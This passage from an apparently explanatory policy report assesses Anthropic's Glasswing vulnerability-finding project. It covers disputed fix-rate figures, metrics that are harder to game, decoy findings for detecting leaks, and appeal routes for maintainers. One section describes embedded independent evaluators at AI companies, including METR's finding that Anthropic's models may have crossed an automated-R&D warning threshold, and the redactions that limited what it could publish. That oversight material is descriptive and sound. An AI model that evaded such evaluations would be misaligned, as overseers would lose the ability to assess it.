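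Patrick Cornelißen, founder of the German outlet KIberblick, checked these figures against Anthropic's dashboard. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) agreed that the individual numbers were right but objected to how VulnCheck had used them. The dashboard counts 629 findings as patched upstream, nearly three times the number the ledger marks as fixed. The fix rate depends on which of these counts one uses and what one divides it by.

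| Calculation | Fix rate | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 217 of 37,966 | 0.6% | All candidates, most of which maintainers have never seen |
| 217 of 5,083 | 4.3% | Ledger entries marked as reported or fixed |
| 629 of 37,966 | 1.7% | All candidates, using the dashboard's count of patches |
| 629 of 5,087 | 12.4% | Findings reported to maintainers, using the same count |

The first rate is more useful for measuring what share of all the candidates anyone has dealt with than for measuring how maintainers respond. It is a poor measure of their response because they can't fix flaws they haven't heard about. It is also an imperfect measure of overall progress, since some of the candidates will turn out to be false.

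The choice between 217 and 629 also changes the trend. VulnCheck reported that Anthropic had recorded only 15 more fixes since September, while the dashboard's count rose by 208 over the same period, from 421 to 629. Garrity had pointed out the mismatch between the two counts in September (Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). One likely explanation is that Anthropic waits for a finding's disclosure period to end before changing its status in the ledger. Anthropic doesn't explain the gap on its dashboard, but it should.

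Garrity also doubted Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings were real, given the number of duplicates. Cornelißen replied that the figure covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms had reviewed, and that Anthropic openly counts duplicates as real. Duplicates inflate the count of flaws much more than the accuracy rate. If all 1,654 duplicates were among the confirmed findings, removing them would cut the confirmed findings from 6,009 to 4,355, but it would also cut the number reviewed to 4,722, so the share that proved real would still be 92%.

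In its ledger, Anthropic uses "duplicate" for a bug that matches another of its own findings, and it marks an entry as withdrawn if others already knew about the flaw. VulnCheck seems to have misread the term. Garrity took the sudden rise in duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic withheld them. Better evidence for Garrity's worry comes from September, when 18 of the findings Anthropic had revealed turned out to have been patched before it reported them.

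None of these figures covers the Glasswing partners' own products. In May, Anthropic reported that Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Mozilla's 271 fixes in one version of Firefox outnumber all the entries marked as fixed in the ledger. VulnCheck's count therefore understates what the whole project has achieved, but outsiders can't tell by how much because most partners don't publish comparable figures.

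VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and gains attention by judging a famous project harshly. Cornelißen mentions this, and thinks it explains the sharp tone but doesn't make the numbers wrong. He has a stake too, because he runs a small AI-assisted search for flaws that has reported 120 findings, and he presents its careful checking as the better approach. He still agrees with VulnCheck that maintainers carry too much of the work.

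The severity ratings support that criticism. According to Garrity, among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. A maintainer who trusted Claude's ratings would often put aside other work for a flaw that could have waited.

VulnCheck also tested whether attackers had used the flaws, and found that they had exploited two of the 442 CVEs it attributed to Anthropic. The flaws may have been unimportant, or defenders may have fixed them before attackers could use them. A host that did its job perfectly would also have an exploitation rate near zero, so this number is weak evidence by itself.

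### Measures that are harder to game

Much of the dispute would disappear if Anthropic grouped its findings by the month it reported them. It had reported 1,596 findings by 22 May, according to a message on a security mailing list that quoted the company. Outsiders can't tell whether the patches since then fixed those findings or later ones, so the share of those 1,596 findings with a patch could be anywhere from about 6% (the 97 patches known in May) to 39% (all 629 patches). A host should publish the share of each month's reports fixed within 90 days, and update it as more fixes arrive.

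A host also has to define what counts as a fix. Anthropic's dashboard defines "patched upstream" as meaning that maintainers have released a fix, while its glossary requires only that a patch has "landed" after the report, which can happen without a release. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, discusses Nisimi's research into "backport gaps", where a project has repaired its main code but not a version that people install. A host should count a flaw as fixed only when users can download the repair in a supported release.

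| Measure | How a host could make it look better | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed flaws fixed in a release within 90 days | Report mostly easy or minor flaws | Released code, and severity ratings from maintainers |
| Time until half of known installations have the fix | Favour products that update automatically | Vendors' figures, download records and internet scans |
| Maintainer hours per fixed flaw | Leave out reports that maintainers rejected | A survey of randomly chosen maintainers |
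| Leaks, and attacks before publication | Avoid looking for them | Access records and decoy findings |

The third measure would discourage a host from sending reports in bulk. Suppose one host sends 1,000 reports, another sends 200, and each set leads to 100 fixes. If maintainers spend two hours checking each report, they spend 20 hours per fix on the first host's reports and four on the second's. A host should publish both fixes and checking hours, because fixes alone would not show this difference, and a host judged only on hours could save maintainers' time by ignoring difficult flaws.

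Installation is the hardest to measure. Internet scans can often identify the software version on a public web server, but not on a hospital's heart monitor. The host could start with the products it can observe and state what share of users they represent. Even an incomplete figure would be more useful to a hospital than a precise count of patches it may not have received.

To detect leaks, the host could plant a few false findings in its store, each describing a weakness in a test server that no one would otherwise have reason to attack. If someone tried that exact attack, the host would know that the store had leaked. The host would have to keep these decoys out of its reports to maintainers, who already receive many false reports.

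An outside auditor could check a random sample of 400 of the 28,365 candidates that nobody had reviewed or reported by November. If 80% were real, the sample result would usually be within about four percentage points of the true rate among all those candidates. At four hours per finding, the work would take 1,600 hours and cost about $180,000 under the earlier assumptions. Governments would know roughly how many of the remaining candidates need fixing, which could affect a repair budget of tens of millions of dollars.

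A university team could do the audit, or a security firm that had no other business with the host or its suppliers. The six firms that already review findings for Anthropic would be checking their own work if chosen. The board members who represent maintainers and outside experts should choose the auditor, and the host should pay the full fee in advance so that a bad result can't affect payment. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, could also examine the host if it took federal money.

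### Outsiders with access to the secrets

An auditor who checks a sample once a year may miss problems that employees see every day. In October 2026 Anthropic began to let six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, work inside the company with Anthropic equipment, office space and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets conditions for independence, including that evaluators should own no shares in the company they examine.

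Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that METR can publish its conclusions without a veto from Anthropic, but that Anthropic can require it to remove some sensitive information. In November, OpenAI announced a similar arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It accepted four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed area of work. They publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

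The first results from Anthropic showed both the value and the weakness of this arrangement. METR examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research, a subject unrelated to vulnerabilities. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models the company had in July was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An adviser who needed the company's permission to publish might have found it harder to say so publicly.

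Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company explained that the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still had to trust METR's judgement about the missing parts.

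A host could give assessors more freedom because it would have no product to protect. It should remove from their reports only details that would help someone attack an unpatched system, or that it had promised a supplier to keep confidential. It should restore details about a flaw once most users have the fix. The assessors could also publish a hash of their complete report on the first day, to show later that the host had not changed the hidden parts.

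These assessors would increase the risk of a leak, but they don't all need to read every exploit. They could watch how staff handle cases and see the full details of a random sample of cases, including some the host rejected. They should also oversample cases involving the host's largest funders.

Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, argued that besides access, evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, EconoTimes reported. For a host, this would mean choosing at least some assessors who have maintained software or handled disclosures. A second team should occasionally check the same sample without seeing the first team's answers. The companies accepted assessors voluntarily and could end the arrangements, whereas a host could write the assessors' rights into its charter.

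### An appeal route for maintainers

Maintainers need a way to challenge a host without waiting for its annual audit. They may think a reported flaw is harmless, or that the host has exaggerated its severity or plans to publish it too soon. A volunteer might also object if the host called their project abandoned and offered to take it over, as some maintainers feared Akrites would do.

cURL's experience with the CVE system shows why an appeal has to be able to change the record. In 2023 Stenberg discovered that someone had obtained a CVE number for an old cURL bug, and that the US government's vulnerability database had rated it critical. He considered it an ordinary bug with no security impact. MITRE would not withdraw the number but marked the entry as disputed, and the database later lowered its rating. In 2024 cURL gained the right to issue CVE numbers for its own code, so strangers could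 no longer do this so easily.

A host could let a maintainer start an appeal by replying to the report with one sentence. Someone who had not worked on the case would have to answer within two working days. If the maintainer still disagreed, the panel of a vendor, a maintainer and an independent expert would decide within another ten days. It could change the severity rating, remove a false report from the host's statistics or order a correction to anything already public. Maintainers would pay nothing and wouldn't need to write a legal argument.

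An appeal should not automatically suspend the disclosure deadline, because a vendor could then gain weeks just by filing one. The panel could allow the usual 14 extra days for a fix that is still being tested, but it should allow none if attackers are already using the flaw and users could protect themselves once they knew about it.

Maintainers should also be able to limit how many reports they receive each week, with an exception for critical flaws. The host would then have to send its most important reports first. The drawback is that the others would stay in its store for longer, and someone else might find them. When a project's queue grows beyond what it can handle in 90 days, the host should offer to pay for help instead of asking the maintainers to work faster.

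The host should publish the number of appeals, how long they took and how often the maintainer won. A low number of appeals wouldn't prove that maintainers were happy, because a tired volunteer may delete a bad report without replying. The auditor should therefore also contact a random sample of maintainers who never appealed, and pay them for their time.
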